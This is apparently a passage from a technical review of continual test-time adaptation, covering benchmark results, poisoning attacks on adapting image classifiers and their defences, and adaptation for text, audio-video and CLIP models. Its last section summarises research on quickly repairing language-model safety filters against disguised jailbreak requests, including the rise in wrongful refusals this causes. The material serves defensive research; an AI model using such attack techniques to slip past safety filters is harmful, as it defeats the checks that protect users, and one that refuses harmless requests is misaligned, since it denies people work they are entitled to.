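Lim and colleagues reran the competing methods in one code base. The table gives accuracy (%) on nine streams per CCC difficulty level and ten orderings of the joined ImageNet-C stream.

| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard | Joined ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.89 | 16.87 | 1.27 | 18.01 |
| ETA | 43.24 | 19.03 | 0.32 | 43.61 |
| ETA with RDumb | 49.47 | 39.42 | 9.77 | 46.39 |
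| ETA with ASR | 51.20 | 41.88 | 17.10 | 47.17 |
| EATA | 49.52 | 39.19 | 0.82 | 47.81 |
| CMF | 49.31 | 40.61 | 0.89 | 48.61 |
| PeTTA | 36.89 | 22.64 | 6.00 | 31.55 |
| ROID | 49.88 | 40.47 | 12.48 | 48.58 |
| ROID with RDumb | 49.69 | 40.05 | 15.41 | 48.00 |
| ROID with ReservoirTTA | 50.86 | 40.89 | 13.71 | 47.34 |
| ROID with ASR | 51.41 | 42.80 | 22.21 | 49.50 |

The 44% improvement that the paper reports on CCC-Hard is relative. Accuracy rises by 6.8 percentage points, from 15.41% to 22.21%, so the best model still misclassifies more than three in four images. The gain is consistent, though, with ASR leading RDumb by 6.3 to 7.3 points on each of the nine streams.

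Elsewhere the differences are small. On the joined ImageNet-C stream, EATA, CMF and the four versions of ROID all fall between 47.3% and 49.5%. Full resets slightly lower ROID's accuracy there and on the two easier CCC levels, because ROID already pulls its weights towards the source, which leaves little damage for a reset to undo. ASR isn't always best on easy streams either. With EATA as the base method, ReservoirTTA scored 51.51% on CCC-Easy and ASR scored 50.40%.

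RDumb's accuracy on CCC-Hard is similar in the two sets of experiments (9.6% and 9.77%), but EATA's is not (8.7% and 0.82%). ETA's accuracy on CCC-Medium also differs (1.1% and 19.03%). Small changes in the code can evidently produce very different results when a method is close to failure, so these figures are not a reliable way to rank methods that lack a reset.

### A stronger network changes the comparison

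The same methods look different on the transformer ViT-B/16.

| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 54.92 | 41.74 | 14.83 |
| ETA | 45.07 | 33.71 | 1.22 |
| REM | 66.16 | 57.99 | 10.97 |
| C-MAE | 51.15 | 43.48 | 26.92 |
| ROID | 60.85 | 52.19 | 14.30 |
| ROID with RDumb | 60.60 | 51.68 | 25.72 |
| ROID with ASR | 61.48 | 53.55 | 28.09 |

Without adaptation, the transformer scores 14.83% on CCC-Hard, about the same as a ResNet-50 with ROID and RDumb. ASR's lead over RDumb shrinks from 6.8 points to 2.4. REM, a variant of entropy minimisation, is well ahead on the two easier levels but scores below the unadapted model on the hardest.

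Better training before release can also replace adaptation. Press and colleagues report 24.3% on CCC-Hard for an unadapted network trained with heavy data augmentation, which is more than ASR achieves with an ordinary ResNet-50. They also report 22.0% for an unadapted ViT-B/16, much higher than the 14.83% in the table, probably because they used different pretrained weights. RDumb's 23.8% improves on that 22.0% by less than two points.

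Small models can fail even with resets. With the very small transformer ViT-Tiny, ROID had 0.10% accuracy on CCC-Hard, which is chance level, and neither RDumb nor ASR improved it. Reset methods can also do worse than no adaptation when batches are small. With four images per batch on a CCC-Easy stream, ASR had 25.58% accuracy and RDumb 17.85%, compared with about 34% for the unadapted ResNet-50.

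### What a reset throws away

A full reset discards useful learning along with the damage, as the earlier test with 20 rounds of hard ImageNet-C corruptions shows. One round lasts about 312 batches, so RDumb resets roughly every third round. RDumb's accuracy with ROID rose to 38.3% by the third round, fell to 35.1% in the fourth, and ended at 35.8%. ASR, which uses partial resets, started at 35.7% and ended at 43.0%, slightly above the 42.1% that RMT reached without resets. So a partial reset can keep much of what the model has learned, at least when the same photographs and corruptions keep returning.

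Another objection is that a fixed reset interval suits a benchmark with a regular schedule. Lim and colleagues made a version of CCC-Hard in which each corruption lasts a random time, and tested one order of corruptions. Adding RDumb's resets to ROID raised accuracy from 9.63% to 14.03% on the original benchmark, but lowered it from 16.51% to 15.99% on the irregular version. Lim and colleagues take this as evidence against fixed intervals. But accuracy with RDumb was higher on the irregular version, and the comparison reversed because ROID without resets improved much more. ASR had about 21.5% accuracy on both versions. The result is good evidence that ASR copes with irregular changes, but weak evidence that they harm RDumb.

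*RDumb++* resets when its entropy and KL detectors find a change, rather than at a fixed interval. On nine CCC-Medium streams it beat RDumb by 2 to 3 points, about the same as ASR's lead over RDumb when both build on ETA. Each stream had one million images, less than a seventh of the full length. Plain RDumb already works well on CCC-Medium, so CCC-Hard would be a more informative test of whether the detectors help.

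ASR is slower than RDumb. With ROID, it takes 0.200 seconds per batch instead of 0.125, partly because it runs the source model on every image to measure disagreement.

### Choosing settings without labels

Every method here has settings to tune, but a deployed system has no labels to tune them with, and its own outputs are a poor substitute. Choosing the setting with the lowest prediction entropy would favour a collapsed model, whose entropy is close to zero. Choosing the one whose predictions are spread most evenly across classes would guard against collapse, but it might select a model that never adapts. Choosing by agreement with the source model might do the same.

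The usual alternative is to tune before release on labelled images with other corruptions. Press and colleagues chose RDumb's reset interval this way, and it carried over well. They also tuned the strength of EATA's penalty on weight changes this way, but that setting carried over poorly. The table gives accuracy (%).

| Penalty strength | Spare corruptions | Joined ImageNet-C | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
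| 100 | 47.1 | 46.7 | 3.8 |
| 2,000 | 44.0 | 41.8 | 8.7 |

The weaker penalty did best on the spare corruptions and on the joined stream, which have 750,000 images each, but it did much worse on CCC-Hard over 7.5 million images. Settings that learn fast score well on a short tuning stream, which ends before the damage appears. Press and colleagues then kept the stronger penalty of 2,000 because it did better on CCC. This choice used the test labels, but it favoured their competitor.

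Lim and colleagues chose ASR's settings on 5% of one CCC-Hard stream, which is also one of the nine in their average. Leaving that stream out barely changes the averages, which are then 22.1% for ASR and 15.3% for RDumb. However, the other eight streams use the same photographs, corruptions and target difficulty, so they don't test whether the settings suit a new kind of stream. Other datasets test this better, and ASR's gains on them with the same settings are smaller.

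The settings also depend on the network. Three of ASR's seven settings differ by factors of 150 to 1,000 between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Lim and colleagues found that small changes to the chosen values made little difference. In another experiment, however, they delayed resets until the score was 0.01 above the running average, and accuracy with ETA on the repeated corruptions fell from 36.90% to 28.29%, below the 35.88% reached with no resets.

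A developer who plans to use resets can at least make the tuning stream realistic. It should last as long as the model will run between releases, use the real system's batch size, and contain corruptions that are left out of the final test. An unadapted copy of the model should run on the same stream for comparison. Labels are available at that stage, and the main requirement is computing time.

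## When an adversary writes the test stream

A tuning stream of corruptions such as fog, however realistic, contains no images chosen to make the model fail. An attacker can choose such images and submit them to an adapting model. If the classifier is frozen, the attacker can target only the prediction for the submitted image. If it adapts, the attacker can also target the update rule, because each image can affect how the model classifies other people's images.

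### What an attacker needs

| Threat | Who is harmed | What the attacker must control | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| An altered image that the model misclassifies | Whoever relies on that prediction | That image | The model, or a similar one on which to prepare the image |
| Hostile images that spoil other predictions in their batch | Users whose images share the batch | Part of the batch | The starting weights; the strongest attacks also use the other images |
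| Hostile images that damage the model over many updates | Everyone who uses the model later | Part of the stream, for some time | The starting weights and, ideally, the model's answers to the attacker's own images |

Frozen classifiers also misclassify altered images, but only a classifier that adapts to its test inputs lets one user's images change the predictions for another user's. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* that adapting to each image separately avoids this danger but usually performs worse than adapting to batches.

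### Hostile images in a shared batch

An attacker can most easily affect other images through the batch statistics. Suppose a channel has one value per image, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 across a batch of 200 images. If ten hostile images with a value of 44 each replace ordinary ones, the mean rises to 6 and the standard deviation to about 9. A typical ordinary image then gets a normalised value of −0.2 instead of 0, and the differences between ordinary images shrink to less than a quarter of their usual size. The later layers therefore receive distorted versions of images that the attacker never altered.

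Wu and colleagues were the first to test such attacks. They assumed a powerful attacker, such as a malicious insider, who knows the model's current weights and can see the other images in the batch. The attacker doesn't need to know which adaptation method the victim uses. The table gives the error (%) on other users' images at severity 3, in batches of 200.

| Dataset | Hostile share | BN-adapt, before and after | Tent, before and after |
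|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 20% | 10.73 / 28.02 | 10.47 / 27.01 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20% | 34.52 / 58.41 | 33.31 / 54.44 |
| ImageNet-C | 10% | 47.79 / 79.03 | 45.45 / 75.01 |

A targeted attack, which tries to make the model assign one particular image to a class the attacker chooses, needed fewer hostile images. On ImageNet-C, the attack succeeded with a 5% share of hostile images in at least 92.8% of trials against each of six adaptation methods. On CIFAR-10-C, it succeeded with a 20% share in at least 82.9% of trials.

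The hostile images in these tests could be any valid pictures, so a person who inspected the batch might notice them. When Wu and colleagues limited the changes to 8/255 per pixel value, the targeted attack on ImageNet-C still succeeded nearly every time, but hostile images had to make up 16% of the batch.

### Attackers with less access

Few attackers can read other users' images or the weights of a model that changes with every batch. Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, did without this access by preparing hostile images on a substitute model. They found that four adaptation methods, including Tent, were generally vulnerable. However, their attacker submits all the hostile images before normal use begins, which is also unrealistic for a service that many people share.

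*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) removed all three advantages. Its attacker knows only the original weights, sees only the images they submit and the model's answers to them, and must act while other people are using the model. The table gives other users' error (%) at severity 5 without an attack and under the most damaging attack tested, with hostile batches spread evenly through the stream.

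| Method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, worst attack | ImageNet-C, no attack | ImageNet-C, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.72 | 73.86 | 63.49 | 78.03 |
| EATA | 18.03 | 45.20 | — | — |
| SAR | 18.94 | 26.80 | 61.26 | 72.58 |
| CoTTA | 16.46 | 18.34 | 63.02 | 68.83 |
| ROID | 16.37 | 19.12 | 53.42 | 59.89 |
| No adaptation | 43.81 | 43.81 | 82.08 | 82.08 |

The last row, the frozen model, is the important comparison because hostile images can't change its answers to other users. On CIFAR-10-C, an attack makes Tent and EATA perform worse than the frozen model. On ImageNet-C, even Tent under attack performs slightly better than the frozen model, which does very poorly at this severity.

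Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation methods are more robust than earlier work suggested. This is fair for CoTTA and ROID, which limit how far updates can move the model, but hard to accept for Tent. On CIFAR-100-C, their strongest attack raised Tent's error from 60.25% to 92.08%, while an older poisoning method lowered it to 33.87%. Tent was already failing on that stream without an attack, and the older method's images may have kept its predictions from narrowing to a few classes.

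Keeping the current weights secret gives little protection, because an attacker can train a copy of the model on the service's outputs for their own images. Averaged over Tent, EATA and SAR on CIFAR-10-C, one attack caused 42.72% error when prepared on such a copy, 42.46% with full access to the live model, and 26.38% with only the original weights. Returning only the predicted class, without probabilities, would make copying harder, though perhaps not by much.

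The newest attacks are also harder to notice. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attack that affects only images carrying a mark chosen by the attacker, such as a small patch on a photographed object. The attacker submits images that make the adapted model assign marked images to one class, while its other predictions barely change. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack succeeded on about 80% to 96% of marked images, depending on the mark and the adaptation method. The distribution of predicted classes stayed close to normal, so the collapse detectors described earlier would probably miss the attack. It works only when the attacker's images and the marked images are in the same batch.

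*FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends the same concern to federated systems, in which many clients personalise a shared model on their own unlabelled data.

### Filters and robust statistics

Several adaptation methods discard uncertain images, but this may not remove hostile ones, because an attacker can make hostile images that the model classifies with great confidence. In *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), hostile images made up 20% of each batch before filtering and still at least 15% of what two filters let through. Nguyen and Nguyen found no benefit from filtering. With one kind of mark on CIFAR-10-C, their attack succeeded 89.59% of the time against Tent, which does not filter, compared with 90.21% against EATA and 95.90% against SAR, which both filter by entropy.

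Protecting the batch statistics addresses the weakness more directly. Wu and colleagues blend the batch mean $\mu_t$ with the stored training mean $\mu_s$, and treat the variance in the same way:

$$\bar\mu = \tau \mu_s + (1-\tau)\mu_t .$$

With $\tau = 0.6$, the blend reduces a hostile shift of 2 in the batch mean to 0.8. It also removes 60% of a useful correction for fog, but accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images began to fall only when $\tau$ exceeded 0.6. Using the blend with an adversarially trained source model cut the targeted attack's success rate to about 20% when 10% of the images were hostile. The adversarially trained model alone helped against a few hostile images, but the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time when 16% were hostile. An attacker who knows about the blend can submit more hostile images, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their remedies don't fully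 solve the problem.

Park and colleagues propose MedBN, which replaces the batch mean with the median. They prove that a single value can move the mean by any amount, while the median stays within the range of the ordinary values if hostile values are a minority. In the example with ten hostile images, the mean moved from 4 to 6. The median would move only to about 4.13 if the ordinary values follow a bell curve.

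The proof covers the channel's centre but not its spread. MedBN still computes the variance as an average of squared distances, now measured from the median, so the ten hostile images would raise the standard deviation from 2 to about 9, almost the same as before. Park and colleagues also tried a median-based measure of spread, which defended well but substantially lowered ordinary accuracy, so they kept the average.

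In the MedBN paper's tests on three datasets with seven adaptation methods, MedBN outperformed the other defences, mostly against an attacker who knew the defence. Nguyen and Nguyen nevertheless report an attack that succeeds against it about 80% of the time. They argue that MedBN's apparent strength comes partly from gradient masking. Small changes to any value other than the middle one don't change the median, so MedBN's gradients give an attacker little information about how to alter the images. Their attacker prepares the images on the original model, which uses means instead of medians, and the images also work against MedBN. An attacker who knows about MedBN would therefore do better to prepare the images on the original model too.

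Networks with group or layer normalisation share no statistics between images. If such a network also predicts before it updates, as Tent does, hostile images can't affect predictions for other images in their batch, only for those in later batches. This would stop any attack that depends on sharing a batch with its victim, but not gradual damage to the weights.

### Limits on what an update can do

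Su and colleagues added defences one at a time to plain entropy minimisation on CIFAR-10-C. The table shows the classifier's error (%) for other users under two attacks, one using confidently misclassified images and the other using uncertain images.

| Defences | Confident hostile images | Uncertain hostile images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.07 | 73.86 |
| Entropy filter | 46.24 | 35.86 |
| Filter and altered copies | 24.01 | 20.05 |
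| Filter, copies and averaged teacher | 20.22 | 19.76 |
| All of these with random restoration | 20.41 | 20.30 |

Requiring the model to give similar predictions for an image and its altered copies helps most against confident hostile images. Altering an image can break up a carefully tuned pattern. The averaged teacher adds a little more improvement, and random restoration adds nothing once the others are in place. Every row uses the same two attacks, so the stronger combinations may look safer than they would against an attack designed for them.

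Nguyen and Nguyen's attack on CoTTA, which uses an averaged teacher, succeeded only about 13% of the time, but a simple change to the hostile images raised that to about 41%. They hadn't designed the attack around the teacher's averaging, so one that was might succeed more often. Averaging doesn't remove consistent pushes on the weights, and an attacker can supply them.

Periodically resetting the model to its source weights would clear any accumulated damage, but the attacker can start again after each reset. If the interval is 1,000 batches of 64, the damage could affect tens of thousands of images before the next reset. Resets do nothing against attacks that work through the current batch's statistics.

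### Whether adaptation protects against attacks

Even if other users can't harm the model, adaptation may not teach it to withstand attacked images. Adaptation works on noise and blur because the model's confident predictions on those images are mostly right. An attacker searches for changes that make the model wrong, and can make it confidently wrong, so a model that learned from its own predictions on attacked images could be training mostly on wrong labels.

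SAFER (Koziak and Guo, 2026, *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*) tries to improve those predictions before the model learns from them. It makes several copies of each image, alters each with some smoothing or frequency filtering, and measures how well each version's features agree with the rest. It then drops the version that agrees least and weights the others by their agreement. If the original scores 0.1 and three copies score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, SAFER drops the original and gives the copies weights of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35. An existing adaptation method then learns from the combined prediction.

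Smoothing weakens most attack patterns, so the unsmoothed original should stand out. Koziak and Guo report better resistance to attacks prepared on a separate model, using three image collections that differ in style or source. An attacker who knew about SAFER could look for a change that survives smoothing, and the copies would then agree on the wrong answer. The printed formula also averages agreement over the whole batch, so clean and attacked images get the same weights, and hostile images can influence the weights used for others.

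The most thorough test of the broader idea is an older paper, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022). It re-examines nine defences that run an optimisation for incoming images before classifying them. Some "purify" the image, altering it to remove the attack, and others adjust the network's parameters or internal activations.

Such defences are easy to overrate because their optimisation can hide the gradients that an attack needs, and any randomness makes those gradients noisy. Croce and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the defence and chose a suitable attack for each one. They computed gradients through the whole defence where they could and approximated them elsewhere. They averaged over repeated runs of random defences, and also tried attacks that use only the predicted class and attacks prepared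 on the same network without the defence.

They also found a flaw in some of the original tests. AutoAttack returns the unaltered image when it fails to fool a model. Researchers who ran it on a robust network and then tested the defended version on the resulting images were therefore using mostly clean images. One defence had 60.9% accuracy when tested this way, compared with 52.2% when the attack had altered every test image.

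The table shows six of the nine defences on CIFAR-10 under L∞ attacks of 8/255. "Static" is the same network without the defence, and the last column shows how many times longer a prediction takes.

| What the defence does | Claimed accuracy | Re-tested | Static | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a layer that solves a differential equation | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Alters the image to raise the model's confidence | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
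| Purifies until altered copies get similar outputs | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Purifies with the help of an attack detector | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Purifies by comparing features of altered copies | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

None of the nine clearly improved on a good static defence, and four made an already robust network weaker. The generative model came closest to succeeding. It raised a network's accuracy from zero to 33.7%, but ordinary adversarially trained networks in the same study kept more than 60% without the extra computation.

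A convincing later counter-example is hard to find. Researchers continue to propose such defences, including *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025). *Auto-ART* warns that published figures for random defences, including newer purifiers based on diffusion models, collapse when tests properly sample the defences' randomness. Adaptation may still help against attacks, but a claimed gain deserves little weight until someone has attacked the complete system, including its update rule.

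### What the defender would have to assume

In their position paper, Dai and colleagues ask what assumptions about the attacker or the defender are needed for adversarial resilience, which includes learning from unlabelled attacks. They leave the question open. The results on poisoning suggest that a defender needs at least a limit on the attacker's share of the stream, since even a median fails once most values are hostile. A service open to anyone can't guarantee such a limit without checking who its users are. The defender also needs some source of correct answers that the attacker can't influence.

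People could provide those answers. Dai and colleagues suggest that a detector could flag possible attacks and a person could label a few of them. People can usually still recognise the object in an attacked image, so the hard part is finding the attacked images. Suppose 100 of 100,000 images are hostile, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of ordinary images. It would flag 1,089 images, of which only 90 are hostile. Checking them all at ten seconds each would take about three hours.

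Dai and colleagues also suggest a generative model that reconstructs an approximation of the clean image. The defender could compare the reconstruction with the attacked image, and a classifier with fixed weights could use the reconstruction without learning from the stream. They stress that the detector or generative model must itself withstand attack. This matters because, in the re-tests, the purifier guided by a detector left its network less robust than before, and the generative model lost more than half its claimed accuracy.

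A defender with a trusted set of labelled images could also test each updated model before releasing it. This test would catch a general loss of accuracy, but it could miss a model that fails only on images with an attacker's secret mark.

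## Text, mixed-sensor and safety classifiers

Maharana and colleagues point out that most research on continual test-time adaptation uses image classifiers. Classifiers of text, sound and video also meet changing inputs, but many are transformers, which have no stored normalisation averages. Replacing those averages brought most of the gain on CIFAR-10-C. Without that option, the defender has to change the weights or how the model combines its outputs.

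### Questions with typing errors and in new languages

In *CTTA-T*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2025) built a test stream from question answering, where a model picks out the words in a passage that answer a question. The model trains on SQuAD, a standard set of English questions, and then receives seven or eleven unlabelled tasks in a row. Some tasks contain corruptions, namely errors from typing, speech recognition or machine translation. Others switch to Spanish, Chinese or Arabic, or to questions from other sources, which are larger changes than input manipulations.

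CTTA-T uses a student and an averaged teacher, as CoTTA does. Each batch goes through four steps:

1. The teacher makes a prediction. If its entropy is high, the teacher predicts several more times with different random units switched off, and gives more weight to the answers on which these runs agree. It discards inputs with too little agreement.
2. The student takes a gradient step towards the teacher's prediction. The system's output is the student's own prediction, made before this step.
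3. The teacher moves towards the student, and moves further when the text has changed more.
4. Some randomly chosen teacher weights return to their source values. CoTTA restores the student's weights instead.

For the third step, CTTA-T keeps a running covariance of the text features and finds the main directions $V$ in which they vary. The teacher's momentum $\alpha$, which CoTTA keeps fixed, depends on how far a new batch turns those directions:

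$$\alpha = 1 - \|V_{t+1} - V_t\|_F^2 .$$

The norm sums the squared changes across all entries. If the sum is 0.05, the teacher takes 5% of its new weights from the student. A lower limit on $\alpha$ prevents larger jumps.

This measure becomes less sensitive as the stream goes on. A batch of 16 texts makes up 9% of the covariance data when it follows 160 texts, but 0.1% when it follows 16,000. The same switch from English to Arabic would therefore change the teacher much less if it came late in the stream.

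The table gives the percentage of answers that match the reference exactly. The seven-task order starts with the three kinds of error and ends with the three new languages. OIL is another teacher-student method, and SoTTA learns from a stored set of inputs balanced across classes. In the last column, the starting model had extra robustness training, called xTune, before release.

| Method | Seven tasks | Eleven tasks | Average of six orders | Average with xTune |
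|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 52.52 | 55.94 | 54.23 | 58.45 |
| Tent | 28.83 | 36.04 | 26.81 | 43.01 |
| OIL | 39.53 | 37.77 | 38.72 | 46.50 |
| CoTTA | 53.81 | 47.65 | 39.09 | 53.90 |
| SoTTA | 35.23 | 47.37 | 40.88 | 50.20 |
| REM | 39.45 | 45.08 | 40.60 | 50.00 |
| SAR | 51.80 | 53.08 | 52.11 | 55.25 |
| CTTA-T | 54.14 | 57.74 | 55.86 | 59.41 |

Tent did worst, and Liu and colleagues report that its outputs became biased towards particular classes, as they do on images. OIL, CoTTA, SoTTA and REM lost 13 to 16 points on average compared with no adaptation. SAR lost only two points on average, so Liu and colleagues' statement that every competing method collapsed on the harder tasks is too strong for SAR.

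CoTTA's results depended heavily on the order of the tasks, with 53.81% in the order shown in the first column and 15.99% in one of the eleven-task orders. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its restoration step, which they say overwrites sensitive weights in the student. Another possible cause is their adaptation of CoTTA to text. The adapted version makes altered copies of each input by replacing and deleting random words, which can change what a sentence means, whereas a slight blur rarely changes what a photograph shows.

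CTTA-T also depends on restoration. Without it, the average fell from 55.86% to 47.63%, well below the result with no adaptation. Replacing the variable momentum with a fixed value of 0.99 lowered the average only to 55.36%, and removing the agreement check lowered it to 55.55%. Restoration, the older idea, therefore provides nearly all the protection, and the new teacher update adds about half a point.

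The benefit of adapting is small even for the best method. CTTA-T gained 1.6 points over the unadapted model, and 1.0 point when the model had already been trained with xTune. The xTune training alone added 4.2 points. In a second test, on the sentiment of reviews and other texts, CTTA-T improved accuracy on all seven datasets. About three quarters of the total gain came from the Japanese dataset, where accuracy rose from 44.08% to 59.26%.

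Liu and colleagues also tested general language models on the questions without adapting the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model from Google, scored 57.31%, while CTTA-T averaged 57.64% over its two starting models. Exact matching counts a correct answer as wrong if the wording differs, which probably lowers the scores of general models more than those of a model trained to copy words from the passage.

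### When the sound or the picture fails

A classifier that receives both sound and video has an advantage over one that receives only images, because a corruption often affects just one of them. Fog on a lens, for example, doesn't affect the sound. To benefit, the classifier has to rely more on the clean input, and updating its weights doesn't guarantee this. *Analytic Continual Test-Time Adaptation for Multi-Modality Corruption* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports tests in which, under severe video corruption, a network that used both inputs and adapted with Tent performed worse than one that used only sound.

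Their method, MDAA, attaches a separate linear classifier to the sound features, the video features and the combined features. The networks that produce the features stay frozen. Each classifier learns by ridge regression, which fits the labels by least squares with a penalty on large weights. If $X$ holds the features of the training examples and $Y$ their labels, the best weights are

$$W = P^{-1}Q, \qquad P = X^\top X + \gamma I, \qquad Q = X^\top Y ,$$

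where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The developer computes $P$ and $Q$ before release, so the deployed system doesn't need the training data. When a new batch $X_t$ arrives with pseudo-labels $\bar Y_t$, MDAA adds to both matrices and solves for $W$ again:

$$P \leftarrow P + X_t^\top X_t, \qquad Q \leftarrow Q + X_t^\top \bar Y_t .$$

The result is exactly what ridge regression would give if fitted to all the source data and accepted test data at once. A gradient step, by contrast, lowers the loss on the current batch but may raise it on earlier data. Suppose there is one feature and the source data give $P = 100$ and $Q = 50$, so the weight is 0.5. A batch that adds 10 to each would give a weight of 1 by itself, but the updated weight is only $60/110 \approx 0.55$.

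This is a strong guarantee against forgetting, but it also preserves any wrong labels the method has stored. A wrong pseudo-label stays in $Q$ permanently, and enough of them can change the weights despite the correct source data. Kinetics50, one of the two datasets in the tests, has 29,204 training clips. Applying 15 video corruptions to its 2,466 test clips gives 36,990 inputs, so a single pass could add more test data than source data if MDAA accepted most of it.

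MDAA limits this risk by choosing which classifier to rely on for each clip. The classifier with the highest top probability becomes the leader and supplies the final prediction. Another classifier learns from the leader only if the leader's top probability is higher than its own by at least 0.001. For example, if the sound classifier gives 80% to "playing guitar" and the video classifier gives 35% to its own top class, the video classifier learns from the sound classifier. The pseudo-label is also soft, and on Kinetics50 it gives about two thirds of the weight to the leader's first choice and one third to its second. Comparing top probabilities this way assumes that a corrupted input lowers confidence, which isn't always true.

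The table gives accuracy (%) at severity 5. Kinetics50-C has 50 kinds of human action, and VGGSound-C has 309 kinds of everyday sound. In the "alternating" columns, the corruption switches between sound and video, and clips arrive in batches of 64. In the other columns, clips arrive one at a time. READ updates only the layer that combines sound and video.

| Method | Kinetics, sound | Kinetics, video | Kinetics, alternating | VGGSound, sound | VGGSound, video | VGGSound, alternating |
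|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 69.28 | 60.71 | 63.17 | 25.04 | 56.10 | 47.23 |
| Tent | 47.88 | 2.98 | 51.22 | 0.35 | 50.84 | 37.20 |
| EATA | 69.45 | 60.77 | 63.23 | 34.98 | 56.38 | 50.00 |
| READ | 49.09 | 3.16 | 64.28 | 9.05 | 3.45 | 48.21 |
| READ with restoration | 45.57 | 52.68 | 52.81 | 11.51 | 44.36 | 35.94 |
| MDAA | 72.75 | 63.80 | 67.95 | 36.08 | 56.53 | 50.60 |

MDAA beats the unadapted model in every column, by 0.4 to 11 points, but does worse on some mild corruptions. With changed brightness on Kinetics50-C, for example, it scored 73.20% and the unadapted model 75.95%. EATA is the only other method that doesn't fall below the unadapted model in any column, and it hardly changes the results on Kinetics50-C. Random restoration, which saved CTTA-T, keeps READ from collapsing completely under video corruption, but READ still does worse than the unadapted model in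 every column.

The gain on Kinetics50-C is hard to interpret because the video tests reuse the same clips under every corruption, so each clip's clean soundtrack appears 15 times. MDAA's accuracy on Gaussian noise was 54.89% when that corruption came first and 67.32% when it came last. MDAA may have learned to handle damaged video, or it may have learned the labels of particular clips when their video was easier to recognise. On VGGSound-C, the order made almost no difference.

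The ablation shows that an update that forgets nothing can still collapse if errors accumulate from bad labels. With ordinary pseudo-labels and no leader rule, the closed-form update had 0.47% accuracy on VGGSound-C with corrupted sound, compared with 25% for the unadapted model. Soft labels alone raised accuracy to 32.50%, and adding the leader rule raised it to 35.82%.

Zhang and colleagues describe MDAA as stable over a wide range of $\gamma$, but its accuracy on the same test was 35.82% with $\gamma = 10$ and 0.36% with $\gamma = 1$, the value they use for Kinetics50-C. A developer would have to choose $\gamma$ before release, since the deployed system has no labels for detecting a poor choice.

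### Models that match images with text

CLIP and similar models classify an image by comparing it with short descriptions, such as "a photo of a dog". The model turns the image and each description into vectors of length one, called embeddings, and picks the description whose embedding is closest to the image's. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images, so one might expect them to need less adaptation.

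Corruptions still reduce their accuracy. *Mint* (2025) traces much of the loss to image embeddings that become too similar because they encode the corruption as well as the object. Suppose the embeddings of two classes are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8), which differ only in the first number. If fog adds 2 to the second number of each, rescaling to length one gives about (0.21, 0.98) and (−0.21, 0.98). The difference between the classes shrinks from 1.2 to 0.42.

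The *Mint* method adapts the model to increase the variance between classes, using pseudo-labels to decide which images belong together. It accumulates averages and gradients over time so it can work with small batches. However, *Uniformity First* (2025), which proposes the competing method UnInfo, found that Mint sometimes had lower accuracy than the unadapted model on two other networks of this type. UnInfo consistently outperformed the unadapted model in the same tests, although Mint's average was sometimes higher than UnInfo's.

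It is still unclear whether stronger pretraining makes adaptation less useful. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 50.44% average accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5 with ViT-L/14, a larger CLIP network, ahead of all competing methods. With more detailed class descriptions, its method still beat ETA by 5.78 points. These comparisons show that the method works on a stronger model, but answering the question about pretraining requires comparing the gain over the unadapted model at each size. The xTune results and RDumb's gain of less than two points on a strong vision transformer on CCC-Hard both suggest that a better starting model has less to gain.

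### Filters for requests to language models

Many companies place a separate classifier in front of a language model to block harmful requests. Attackers respond by disguising the requests, and new disguises appear after the classifier is released. The developer can label examples, so this setting resembles CAR more than test-time adaptation.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a developer could repair a filter after seeing very few successful attacks. A language model generates attacks similar to each example, up to 1,000 per attack strategy. The developer then fine-tunes the filter on the original examples, the generated ones and harmless requests. Generating examples this way would have helped the few-example image defences, which had no comparable way to produce many new attacks of the same kind from one captured image.

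The tests covered six attack strategies, with Llama Guard 2 as the filter for three language models of the time. With one example of each strategy, fine-tuning cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on variants that the developer hadn't seen. Over both kinds of test, the average attack success rate was 12% when the developer repeated the original examples and about 1.3% with the full set of generated examples. Filtering by text patterns worked nearly as well on attacks of the same kind but much less well on the variants.

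The unseen variants belong to the six strategies in the training data, so the 93.6% doesn't measure protection against a new strategy. Peng and colleagues assume that someone can identify a successful attack after it happens. They acknowledge that this may be too late if a single harmful answer can cause serious damage.

All five repair methods also increased wrongful refusals of harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, but fine-tuning increased them least. The fine-tuning data included other WildChat requests, so the increase could be larger for users who write differently. For each rise of 0.1 percentage points in the refusal rate, a service with 10 million harmless requests a day would wrongly refuse another 10,000 of them daily.

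### Updating a filter again and again

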